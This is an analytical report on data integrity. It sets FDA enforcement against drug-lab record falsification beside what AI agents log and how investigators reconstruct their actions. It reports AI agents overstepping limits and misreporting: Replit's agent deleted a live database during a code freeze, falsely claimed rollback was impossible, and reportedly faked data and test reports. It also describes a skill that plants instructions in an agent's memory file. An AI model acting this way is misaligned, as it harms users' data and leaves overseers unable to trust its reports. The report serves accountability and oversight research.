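Setting back a system's clock makes it easier to pass off a repeated test as the original. A 2017 letter in the Ofni collection reports that analysts at a maker of active ingredients admitted to setting back the clocks on their liquid chromatography systems and repeating analyses. They overwrote or deleted the first results, and the firm reported only the repeats that passed. Investigators found the clock changes by reviewing audit trail data but could not recover the first results. Seven of the firm's systems had their audit trails switched off, which would have made the same trick harder to detect on them.

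Other analysts left the test data in place but changed how the software displayed and processed it. At Jinan Jinda, a stability test in September 2015 showed too much of an unknown impurity. The laboratory stopped the analysis and tested a new sample, which showed the same impurity peak. Somebody then rescaled the plot so the peak was no longer visible and set the software to exclude it from the calculation. Both steps leave the signal in the raw data, so an inspector with the electronic file can restore the scale and see the peak, but a reviewer with only a printout cannot.

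The firm that switched on its trail the day before an inspection had also set its software in advance to ignore any peaks that appeared during four fixed periods of an impurity test. The FDA wrote in its letter that this had no scientific justification and could hide impurities.

A subtler method is to alter the measurement of the standard, a preparation of known strength that the laboratory compares its samples with. If an analyst trims 5% off the standard's peak, every sample in the run appears about 5% stronger, without any change to the sample peaks. McDowall warns reviewers to look for this, and reports that a quarter of the FDA's data-integrity citations from 2005 to 2017 involved how laboratories measured peaks.

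A trail full of such changes does not by itself prove fraud. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation*, a news item from ECA Academy, a training body for drug manufacturers, reports that inspectors found about 9,000 entries in the trail at the Czech firm Interpharm Praha. More than 5,000 of these recorded deletions, manual measurement of peaks and similar actions. So many changes justify a closer look, but someone still has to go through the entries and ask the analysts for their reasons.

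### Leaving out the failures

Analysts may not need to alter any results if they can delete the ones they don't want. The FDA's *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd* (2017) concerns a laboratory that checked its instruments by injecting a standard repeatedly. In the passage reproduced in Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter*, an analyst told the investigator that the laboratory made more injections than the procedure required and then deleted any undesirable result. If a procedure called for six injections with closely matching results, for example, an analyst could make eight, delete the two that didn't match, and keep six genuine results. The audit trail exposed the practice by showing that somebody had permanently deleted the last injection.

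Over two days in July 2015, Jinan Jinda's staff made seven injections to test a drug batch for impurities. They deleted the first five, renamed the other two and reported that those two met the specification. The audit trail showed all seven.

Testing into compliance, or repeating a test until it passes, does not require deleting anything. The firm that set its clocks back had found an unknown peak in one batch. A different analyst retested the batch five days later, the peak did not appear, and the firm relied on the second test without investigating the first. The second result may have been right. USV also accepted a passing retest after a failed identity test. It investigated more than a year later, when it was probably too late to find out what had happened, and could only conclude tentatively that the analyst might have made a mistake.

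Rules on retesting are meant to remove a laboratory's discretion over retests in advance. Able's procedure required the laboratory to write down the number of retests before starting and to involve a second chemist, but the laboratory did neither for one batch that the inspectors examined.

Missing failures can also mislead a regulator about which tests are worth doing. In March 2004 Able asked the FDA to let it stop checking whether the active ingredients in a painkiller were evenly mixed. For a number of batches, it submitted passing results but not the initial failures. The FDA approved the request that September, and inspectors found the missing results in 2005.

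Because of a labelling error, clinics in an Applied Therapeutics trial gave children 80% of the planned dose between March and June 2021. The company told the clinics about the mistake that June, but its report to the FDA gave the planned doses instead of the actual ones. The FDA learned of the error when it inspected a clinic. No audit trail on the report itself would have revealed the error, because the figures were wrong from the start.

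Routine file cleanup can have the same effect as deliberate selection. One laboratory in the Ofni collection freed disk space by copying raw data to a CD and deleting the originals. Unsupervised staff picked the files by hand, and the system had no audit trail, so the firm could not show that everything had been copied.

### How common is forgery?

None of these letters gives an example of somebody rewriting an entry in a working audit trail so that it was false. The Jinan Jinda letter comes closest, because it states that analysts "manipulated and deleted audit trails", but its specific examples are all deletions. The suspicious spreadsheets were a substitute for an audit trail rather than an altered one. It was usually easier to keep a test out of the trail, or to delete it with privileges the firm had granted, than to forge an entry.

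Drug makers also forge records, and it would be wrong to assume they seldom do. Able's staff both omitted and forged data, and recent cases include records of work nobody did. In one case (RAPS, 2024), a company's only sterility analyst said he routinely skipped some batches and fabricated their records. The test records did not match the biometric access data, and four batches failed when tested. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a microbiologist who documented collecting samples and admitted under questioning that nobody had taken them.

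Staff can also falsify the physical evidence. ECA Academy's *Warning Letter to an Indian Manufacturer of OTC Products* reports that staff threw away plates used to check workers for microbes and put new ones in the incubator under identical labels. The original plates had visible growth and the replacements had none the next day, so even an accurate reading of the replacements would have produced a false record.

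An audit trail offers little protection when an analyst types in a result for a test that never happened, because it will correctly record the analyst's name, the time and the invented number. Inspectors caught the people who did this by questioning them or by comparing the record with something outside it. The FDA's *Shiva Analyticals Private Limited* (2025) describes torn printouts from laboratory balances in the waste area of a testing laboratory in India. The weights on them differed from those in the test records. The FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), in a passage quoted by ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter*, describes a firm trying to remove two large garbage bags of analytical documents as an inspection began.

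Storage that nobody could alter would have preserved the deleted results at USV and Jinan Jinda, and the children's assessments in Q-global. It would not have helped with Hospira's "Test" folder, which the audit trail did not cover, or with weights that Able's analysts made up. Records of an AI agent's work have the same weak points. An operator could protect every entry in a log of tool calls and still have no record of what the agent did through a connection the log did not cover.

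## What did enforcement achieve, and where did it fall short?

US drug law lets the FDA act on a bad record without proving that anyone received a bad drug. That power helped the agency penalise several large frauds, though often years after the first warning. Some of the same companies later broke the rules again.

### Why a missing record is an offence

Under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US drug statute, a drug is adulterated if its manufacturer breached CGMP. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, breaking any one CGMP regulation is enough, including the requirement to keep complete test data. If a laboratory throws away a failed result, the batch is therefore legally adulterated, even if the failure was a fluke, and the company may not ship it across state lines.

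Bloomberg Law's *Amidst a Rising Tide of FDCA Criminal Enforcement* (2016) explains that selling an adulterated drug is a misdemeanour even if the seller did not know of the breach and a contractor caused it. It becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the seller meant to defraud or mislead, or has a previous conviction under the same law. Prosecutors can also charge a senior executive who was responsible for the area but took no part in the misconduct. On that basis, the chief executive of KV Pharmaceutical pleaded guilty to misbranding after his company made oversized morphine tablets, and a judge sent him to jail for 30 days.

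Under the adulteration rule, the FDA has to prove only that a firm should have kept a record and did not. Without the rule, a firm would gain by thoroughly destroying its failing results, because nobody could show what they had been. In the invented incident, a similar rule would put the operator at fault for not recording what the 02:13 approval was for, whether or not that approval covered the deleted table.

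The FDA also needs a right to see the records. An FDA inspection guide cites section 704 of the same Act, which requires firms to keep prescription-drug records readily available for review. Section 704(a)(4) lets the agency request records without visiting. *FDA compliance chiefs detail FY2023 trends, plans for FY2024* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that 28% of that year's CGMP warning letters rested on evidence from records requests. Refusing to let the agency see or copy records is also a violation, and accounted for 5% of drug warning letters.

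### The ladder of sanctions

The FDA usually starts with a list of findings and moves to stronger measures if the firm does not fix the problems, although it can skip steps. The last column of the table shows when Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, reached each step.

| Step | What happens | Ranbaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings (Form 483) | Inspectors leave the firm a list of the most significant violations | 2006 |
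| Warning letter | The FDA publishes a detailed account and asks for a reply, typically within 15 business days | June 2006 |
| Import alert | Officials can refuse the firm's drugs at the border | September 2008 |
| Application Integrity Policy | The FDA stops reviewing the affected applications until it is satisfied that the data are reliable | February 2009 |
| Consent decree | The firm agrees to a court order, and breaking it is contempt of court | January 2012 |
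| Prosecution | The government seeks fines, forfeiture or prison | Guilty plea, May 2013 |

The FDA's mid-level sanctions have a low standard of proof. Under *Import Alert 66-78*, officials may refuse a drug if its manufacturing controls "do not appear to conform" to CGMP. The *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of procedures for FDA staff, does not require proof of fraud either. It applies to "wrongful acts", which include bribery and false statements but also a pattern of errors due to incompetence or negligence. If the acts cast doubt on a whole plant, the agency can stop reviewing every application that relies on the plant's data. The firm then has to commission an independent audit and write a plan to make its data reliable.

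The FDA seldom goes that far. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* names only four drug firms, two of them out of business, and the list's revision history shows no addition of any kind since 2011. The agency also cannot force a company to recall a drug, according to its introduction to CGMP, though it can warn the public and seize the stock.

### The generic-drug scandal

The Application Integrity Policy dates from 1991 and followed a scandal in which generic drug makers corrupted both the data and some of the officials who reviewed it. In 1989, Par Pharmaceuticals admitted bribing FDA chemists to speed up approvals, and Vitarine admitted defrauding the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms*. The FDA moved to take more than two dozen of the two companies' drugs off the market permanently and announced inspections of another 20 leading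 manufacturers.

Several people went to prison. The Pink Sheet reported that a former executive vice president of Bolar Pharmaceutical was sentenced to four years without parole and fined $1 million for submitting false data and obstructing the investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Makers of Generic Drugs Admit Fraud* (1992) reported that Bolar's former director of quality assurance, whose job was to catch bad records, pleaded guilty to filing fabricated batch records for an anticonvulsant.

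The officials fared better. The Pink Sheet reported that an FDA review chemist who took more than $78,000 in illegal gratuities got a year of work release and a $10,000 fine. An audit trail's usefulness depends on the outsiders who read it, and in this case some of them were taking money from the firms. In 1992, Congress gave the government power to debar companies and people convicted of corrupting the approval of generic drugs. The FDA debarred no generic drug companies under the law in its first 15 years.

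### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy is the best-known case of this kind because the penalty was large and the case took so long. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning letter to a Ranbaxy site in New Jersey as early as October 2002. The sequence in the table begins with a June 2006 letter to the company's plant at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, almost seven years before the guilty plea.

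Much of the case concerned stability tests of drugs in storage. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that Ranbaxy's US subsidiary admitted giving the FDA false dates for tests on several antibiotics. Some tests that should have been months apart took place on the same day or within a few days, so they revealed little about how the drug changed over time. The subsidiary also admitted keeping samples for unknown periods in a refrigerator that did not meet the required storage conditions. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* adds that Ranbaxy submitted test data for samples that did not exist.

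Ranbaxy's consultants told it in 2003 and 2005 about CGMP violations at two Indian plants. In 2013 a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million: a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims over drugs that government health programmes had paid for. Dinesh Thakur, the former executive who had sued on the government's behalf, received about $48.6 million of the money.

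The import alert had kept drugs from the two plants out of the United States since 2008, so patients had some protection before the plea. But in November 2011, while the case was still open, the FDA let Ranbaxy launch its generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, according to Eban (2013) in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*.

The consent decree was probably more useful than the fine. It required Ranbaxy to bring in an outside expert to audit its applications, withdraw any that contained false data, and set up a separate office of data reliability. It also let the FDA act quickly. The agency barred another Ranbaxy plant, in Toansa, from supplying the US market 12 days after inspectors issued findings there on 11 January 2014.

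Discouragingly, Toansa had new violations eight months after the plea. The FDA had already barred a plant at Mohali in September 2013. Sun Pharma completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in 2015, and in 2023 it received a letter about Mohali's non-compliance with the decree.

### When a contractor's data fail

A generic drug maker often pays a contract research firm to show, in a small trial, that its product behaves in the body like the original. If regulators stop trusting the firm, every medicine that depends on its trials is in doubt. French inspectors who visited GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad in 2014 found that staff had manipulated electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, apparently over at least five years. The European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had studied. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700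 and keeping more than 300 that had enough evidence from other sources.

The agency acted because the manipulation was so systematic that it could no longer trust how the site ran its trials, though it had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. National authorities could delay a suspension if patients had no adequate alternative, because strict enforcement of record standards can itself harm patients.

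The drug makers had not falsified anything themselves, but they lost sales because of a contractor's records. The threat of such losses should encourage companies to audit their contractors, but an audit may not be enough. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Data Integrity Remains Challenging For API Manufacturers* cites a later case of alleged contract-research fraud, which forced the downgrading of more than 100 generic drug applications in the United States. It suggests that agency inspectors may have been the only people able to discover the problem.

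### What the citation counts measure

Reliable counts of data-integrity violations are scarce. In the master's thesis *Data Integrity in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Rogers (2019) notes that such problems are hard to quantify and that warning letters and inspection citations provide a tangible record of them. The FDA sent 1,263 warning letters about drugs in fiscal years 2009 to 2018, but that figure covers violations of every kind.

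Counts of the share of warning letters with data-integrity problems vary widely. Rx-360 put it at 68% for 2017, while *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) found such problems in 15% of 85 letters posted in 2025. The difference is not a reliable measure of decline, because different consultants compiled the figures and there is no agreed line between a data-integrity violation and ordinary bad record-keeping. The mix of firms also affects the share. Firms that skip a test have no result to delete, and the most common violation in the 2025 letters was failing to test the identity of ingredients.

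In 2024, an FDA compliance officer still called data integrity "the biggest issue" investigators identify in the field (Craven, 2024, *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections*). Pink Sheet's *FDA And EU Regulators Find Data Integrity Lapses* reports that almost half of the EU's non-compliance reports on drug manufacturing mention data integrity. Like the warning letters, those reports cover only sites that failed.

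The number of warning letters also depends on how much the agency inspects. RAPS's *Experts say FDA enforcement focus unchanged* reports that manufacturing warning letters fell from 106 in fiscal 2020 to 42 in fiscal 2021, following a drop in inspections. The decline therefore doesn't show that drug makers became more honest.

Counts of warning letters leave out some inspection findings. Financial Advisor's *America’s Love Affair With Cheap Drugs Has a Hidden Cost* reports that FDA inspectors alleged so many infractions at a plant owned by Mylan, then the second-largest generic drug maker, that the agency drafted a warning letter. In July 2017 senior officials decided not to send it and left Mylan to fix the "data integrity" issue itself. The FDA said it weighs inspection findings, follow-up with the company and other factors before issuing a letter, but did not say specifically why it had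 not sent this one.

### Too few inspectors, with too much notice

The FDA's foreign inspections have been weaker than its domestic ones. American plants usually had no warning of an inspection, while foreign plants had up to 12 weeks, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), a law firm's alert. That is ample time to delete files. In May 2025 the FDA promised to expand unannounced visits abroad, calling the old arrangement a "double standard". It said that its inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, despite the notice. Foreign plants may be worse, or the agency may pick riskier ones to visit, but in either case plants probably used the notice to conceal some violations.

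The FDA still needs inspectors to make unannounced visits. The agency carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 36% fewer than in fiscal 2019, according to RAPS's *GAO finds persistent challenges in FDA’s ability*, which covers a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. According to GAO figures in MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025), the FDA hired 105 inspectors between 2022 and 2024 and lost about as many, which left around 230. A third of those lacked the experience to inspect a foreign plant on their own. GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety* estimates that training new inspectors takes two to three years.

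In 2025 the government also laid off nearly 70 staff who arranged inspectors' travel and logistics, according to OR Manager's *FDA inspections slow as support staff layoffs strain overseas oversight* (2025). The health department replied that inspectors "were not directly impacted", but current and former staff said the layoffs had slowed inspections.

*Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026), an article mainly about food, reported that departures from the FDA were continuing in September 2026. The FDA has been trying out one-day inspections to stretch its staff, but former officials told Perrone that these are not equivalent to traditional visits, which can take a week or more to document serious problems. An inspector would struggle to work through thousands of audit trail entries in a day. The agency defends itself by saying that inspections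 are only one of its tools. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) described its reforms as a more "risk-informed" approach, which in principle should direct inspectors to the plants that most need them.

The FDA has so few inspectors that it depends on insiders, and whistleblowers were important in both the Able and Ranbaxy cases. But insiders have less incentive to come forward than Thakur's payment suggests. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, but only if somebody made a false claim for payment. Genovesi's *U.S. FDA Continues Data Integrity Focus* describes *Rostholder v. Omnicare*, in which a court ruled that a CGMP violation does not by itself make such a claim false, because government health programmes pay for any drug the FDA has approved, even an adulterated one. An employee who can prove that a laboratory deleted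 failed test results may therefore give the FDA a strong case and still have no claim to a reward.

### Honest mistakes and repeat offenders

Manufacturers complain that the rules punish poor paperwork as if it were fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's article, some argue that many violations are unintentional and result from expectations that the FDA had never spelled out. The law makes no exception for minor breaches, so in theory a company could face prosecution over a "technical" discrepancy that affected no patient. In practice, according to the same article, the government usually scales its response to the severity of the offence and the risk to patients.

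The FDA responded with data-integrity guidance, published in draft in 2016 with worked examples. In the final version, the FDA says the rules allow "flexible and risk-based strategies" and tells firms to concentrate on risks to patients and products. It also makes executives responsible for creating a culture in which employees report problems. The advice is sensible, but it does not remove the temptation to satisfy an inspector with procedures. Able's chemists falsified results even though the company had suitable procedures on paper.

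Repeat violations suggest that some firms correct little beyond the specific faults inspectors list. The FDA's head of drug compliance said at the conference Al-Faruque covered that about 45% of the agency's CGMP warning letters in fiscal 2023 followed a reinspection, and that her office takes repeat findings into account. Firms that pass a reinspection do not get a letter, so the figure is not the share of firms that reoffend.

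### Did the rules reduce falsification?

The most encouraging numbers come from clinical trials. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* covers 2,836 inspections and reports that the share producing a Form 483 fell from 23.5% in 2017 to 10.4% in 2023. Using a share of completed inspections removes the distortion caused by doing fewer of them. Rogers also found that results improved in the FDA's inspections of premarket drug research, although significant data-integrity problems remained.

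These figures are consistent with enforcement having worked, but the FDA may also have chosen different sites or become more lenient, and some researchers may have learned to hide problems better. The figures also count violations of every kind, not only false data, and they come from research sites, where the work and the pressures differ from those in a factory.

For manufacturing, none of the evidence here shows whether companies falsified less data or inspectors detected less falsification. In a convincing test, inspectors would visit a random sample of plants every few years and search their electronic records the same way each time. The cases do show that enforcement removed certain products and plants from the market and forced Ranbaxy to let outsiders audit its data. Violations recurred at Ranbaxy, however, so even a $500 million penalty did not reliably change how its plants operated.

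Regulators can also test the drugs themselves, which does not depend on the manufacturer's records. The FDA had tested only periodic samples, but in November 2026 it announced that it would test more prescription drugs for impurities and other quality problems (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). The announcement followed a ProPublica investigation that found the agency had not regularly tested drugs from factories with serious violations. Wider testing should expose some records that declare a bad batch good, but it will not catch a laboratory that invents results for tablets that happen to be sound.

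## What do AI agents record today?

Someone investigating an AI agent can often look beyond the agent's own records, because the agent acts on other systems, such as databases or mail servers, that may keep their own logs. The investigator may also have files that the harness stored and, if someone questions the agent, its answers. These sources differ in what they cover and in how far an outsider can trust them.

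### Four sources of evidence

The table shows what each source might contain in the invented incident, in which an agent deleted a live customer table at 02:14.

| Source | What produces it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The model, at the end of the job or when someone asks | "I cleared the test data", or an apology |
| Transcript | The harness, during the session | The employee's instruction, the visible reasoning, the delete command and the result that came back |
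| Harness or tool log | The harness or the tool, during the session | When the command started and ended, and whether it returned an error |
| Log of the system acted on | The database | A deletion at 02:14 under the shared service account |

The agent's report is the easiest record to get and the weakest evidence. The model generates it after the event and can write "I cleared the test data" whether or not that is true. The transcript is better evidence because the harness stores it during the work. But it contains only the commands the model requested and the text that came back, which may not match what changed on the other system.

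The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a case where that difference mattered. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, reportedly failed to create a folder but carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move a user's files there and overwrote all but one of them. Moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the folder's intended name, so each file moved replaces the one before. A transcript of such a session could show a series of successful moves. The user, Anuraag Gupta, posted a record of his session, so others could look for where it went wrong.

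The database log is the best evidence of what happened to the customer table, since it does not depend on the model or the harness. But it cannot show which instruction led to the deletion or, because the login is shared, which program sent the command. A harness log can help connect the deletion to the transcript, particularly if both records use the same identifier for each tool call. However, the same software often writes both, so one fault could drop a call from each. A match between the transcript and the database log is therefore stronger confirmation than a match between the transcript and the harness log.

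### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English instructions. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's entire database during a "code freeze", when it wasn't supposed to change anything.

Much of the story that spread came from the agent's own answers, which Lemkin posted and Tom's Hardware quoted in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, and it said yes. It told him that data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies was lost, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the disaster 95 out of 100 when he asked for a score. Lemkin's question had supplied the accusation, and a model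 can write a plausible motive without having any record of one, so these answers may not be a real confession, even though they read like one.

At least one of the agent's answers was wrong. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked. Lemkin had also complained that the agent hid bugs with made-up data and false reports about a software test.

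The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent may not have known this. SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, a first-hand account from Lemkin's company, accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The recovered data prove that the agent's statement was false, but not that it was a cover-up.

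The evidence for the deletion itself is better. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and he promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reports. But Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, quotes Lemkin as saying later that he should have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database, because he would have found that it was wrong. Both statements could be true if the agent deleted the live copy and a backup survived. The database's own log could show what the agent deleted and when. Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack notes, so his readers could not reconstruct the session.

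The agent's account was also a poor guide to who was responsible. The agent called the freeze a protection "specifically designed to prevent" this kind of damage, which suggests a technical lock that failed. SaaStr writes that Replit's design made a true code freeze impossible to enforce, so the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. SaaStr also had not realised that the development and live versions of its app shared one database. An investigator who relied on the agent's apology would try to find out how the agent broke through a barrier that Replit had never built.

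According to the guide The Stack quotes, a rollback discards later changes to the whole project, including the "AI conversation context". Rolling back to recover the database could therefore also remove the conversation in which the agent deleted it, unless Replit or the user had another copy. SaaStr reports that after the incident Replit strengthened its checkpoints, which save the code, the conversation and the state of the database. Checkpoints help restore a project, but snapshots taken before and after a deletion do not necessarily show which command caused it.

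### What investigators can recover from OpenClaw

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what an agent leaves on a computer, using OpenClaw as its example. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can send email, control a web browser and run commands.

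Gruber and Hilgert first read the source code to learn where the program might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and carried out one action at a time, saving a copy of the whole disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. After filtering out unrelated system activity, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

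| Files | What they hold | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the provider returned | Do not include the full input the model received |
| Settings and backups | The model, messaging channels and permissions | Show the settings only at certain moments |
| Memory notes | Facts the agent saved for later sessions | Change over time, and people can edit them by hand |
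| Scheduled-job records | What the agent was due to do, and when each job ran | The details of a run may be in a separate session file |
| Subagent register | Which temporary helper agents ran, and for what task | By default, entries expire about 60 minutes after creation |
| Runtime logs | Starts and ends of tool calls, and other program events | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |

The transcripts contain the most detail. They record each tool call's name, unique identifier and arguments, such as the command to run. A later entry records the result under the same identifier, so an investigator can match each request to its result. This entry includes the output, the time and an error flag. For a command run on the computer, it may also include the duration and the exit code, a number that normally indicates success or failure. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it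 from an index and renames the transcript file, but leaves the contents on the disk.

The runtime logs use the same identifiers, so investigators can check the transcript against them. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that if a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. This check works only while the logs last, and OpenClaw deletes logs more than a day old when its logging component starts up or its logging settings change. People naturally restart a program after an incident, and if a day has passed, this could delete the logs the investigator needs. US drug makers, by contrast, must keep an audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to.

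Entries in OpenClaw's subagent register can disappear even faster. The main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, and some settings remove the subagent's entry as soon as it finishes. The subagent's transcript often survives, but OpenClaw labels the main agent's instructions there as messages from the "user". An investigator who read only the transcript could conclude that a person had given those instructions.

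### What OpenClaw does not store

OpenClaw builds the model's input from the conversation, memory notes, settings and general instructions, but does not store the assembled text. An investigator can rebuild some of it from the transcript, which includes file contents that the agent read or wrote through its tools and marks where OpenClaw condensed a long conversation. But the transcript would not record a person's edits to a memory note outside OpenClaw.

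Suppose a memory note in the invented incident wrongly described the customer table as test data, and an employee corrected the note the next morning. The investigator would find an accurate note and see no apparent cause for the mistake. If the model ran on a provider's servers, the harness must have sent the full input there, so the provider had a complete copy at least briefly. Whether that copy still exists depends on how long the provider keeps such requests.

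OpenClaw also does not explicitly record which tools were available to the agent at a given moment. Gruber and Hilgert found lists of tools in the runtime logs, but the lists did not identify the session, so an investigator would have to match them to sessions by time before the logs expired. The session data sometimes included a separate report on the model's instructions, which named the tools but left out the full descriptions the model received. This gap would matter in the invented incident, where the provider blames the operator for giving the agent the power to delete live data.

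The transcript can also contain more than the user saw, because with some models OpenClaw shows only the final answer and keeps the reasoning and tool details in the file. If the agent's reasoning had mentioned that the table might be live, an investigator could not assume that the person who clicked "approve" had read that.

Running the agent again may not fill these gaps. Even when Gruber and Hilgert fixed everything they could control, identical requests did not always leave identical traces. When asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job or edit a file of things it checks periodically, so an investigator who finds no scheduled job cannot conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and memory notes varied. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the variation to randomness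 in the model's output, small differences in the assembled input, and changing responses from outside services.

The study covered one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. It left out network traffic and working memory, and did not test how well the evidence survives over long periods. Other agents may keep less. Gruber and Hilgert compare their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together, in which Walker and colleagues recovered no structured log of tool calls. AutoGen's developers had been phasing out its runtime logging, but Walker's team was also not looking for that kind of record, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

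### Access controls and tracing tools

OpenClaw's files are all on one machine, but a company's agent may work across many systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to such systems. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* compares it to a USB-C port because it replaces a custom connection for each product with a shared one. MCP's July 2026 release lets a company's IT team grant or revoke an agent's access through the identity service the company already uses for staff.

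Duraphe calls this a real improvement, but MCP still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. Permission to use a system doesn't show what the agent did there. In the invented incident, the identity service could show that the operator had let the agent connect to the database, but not that the agent deleted a table. The harness and the database connector could each log the tool call, but without a common standard they may record different details under different identifiers, so an investigator may struggle to match the two entries.

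Developers can also use tracing tools, which divide a run into timed steps called spans. One span might cover a request to the model, and the next might cover a tool call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data, includes conventions for naming the details of model requests and tool calls. Common names make it easier to combine records from different products, but they do not ensure that developers record these details or that companies keep them.

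Nian and colleagues doubt that tracing is enough for an audit. They cite *AgentOps*, a 2024 paper by Dong, Lu and Zhu that surveyed 17 tracing tools and proposed a standard set of spans. Dong, Lu and Zhu acknowledged that they might have missed links between steps, and they offered no way to assign responsibility or protect the records from changes. Nian and colleagues add that current traces rarely identify retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate phases. The survey is two years old, and the products have probably changed since.

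Recording more detail doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. For each call, it records the name, full arguments, output and time, and whether its rules allowed the call, blocked it or referred it to a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Privacy is a better reason to leave details out, because the full text of a database query and its result may contain customers' personal data.

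### What 617 security findings can show

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects for security weaknesses, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their scanner, Agent Audit, searches a program's code and settings for risky patterns without running it. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept text from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

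None of these findings measures what the projects log. Nian and colleagues argue that a trustworthy record requires security. This is convincing for some faults, such as one agent being able to impersonate another, which may cause a log to name the wrong agent. It is less convincing for unchecked input, which accounts for most of the findings, because a harness could accept a malicious command and still record it perfectly. A harness could also be well secured and record nothing.

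The count is also uncertain because it covers the scanner's findings, not confirmed faults. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings, and an automatic check classed 615 as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw intentionally gives its extensions. The false-positive rate may be different for the six projects.

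Nian and colleagues call the scan a conservative lower bound. They acknowledge that its evidence is only indirect, that it relies on their own tool, and that it excludes commercial products, which may have internal audit systems that don't appear in public code. Some of the six projects are research software, such as MLAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that run machine-learning experiments, so they may not be representative of the agents businesses use.

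The OpenClaw scan found a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, that included an instruction to modify the agent's long-term memory file. OpenClaw adds that file to the model's instructions in later sessions, so a malicious skill could use the same method to change the agent's behaviour long after the user had forgotten installing it. Because OpenClaw does not store the full input for each session, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the altered text was in the model's input when the agent acted.

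In a more direct test of agent records, similar to Gruber and Hilgert's experiment, researchers would have several agents carry out a known set of actions, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. They would then count how many of those actions appear in the stored records with the details an auditor needs, and repeat the count a day, a month and a year later.

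## Can an action be traced to a responsible person or company?

The database log in the invented incident names only a service account that several programs and people share. FDA inspectors cite drug laboratories for the same fault. Giving the agent its own account would help, but the account name still would not show who gave the instruction, which model carried it out, or who had authority to allow it.

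### What an account name leaves out

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says people commonly give an agent their own password and warns that this lets the agent impersonate them. If an agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account, the log names the employee for everything the agent does. This undermines non-repudiation, which means having enough proof of who took an action that the person cannot credibly deny it. The employee could blame the agent for a deletion the employee typed, or take the blame for one the agent chose, and the log entry might look the same in both cases.

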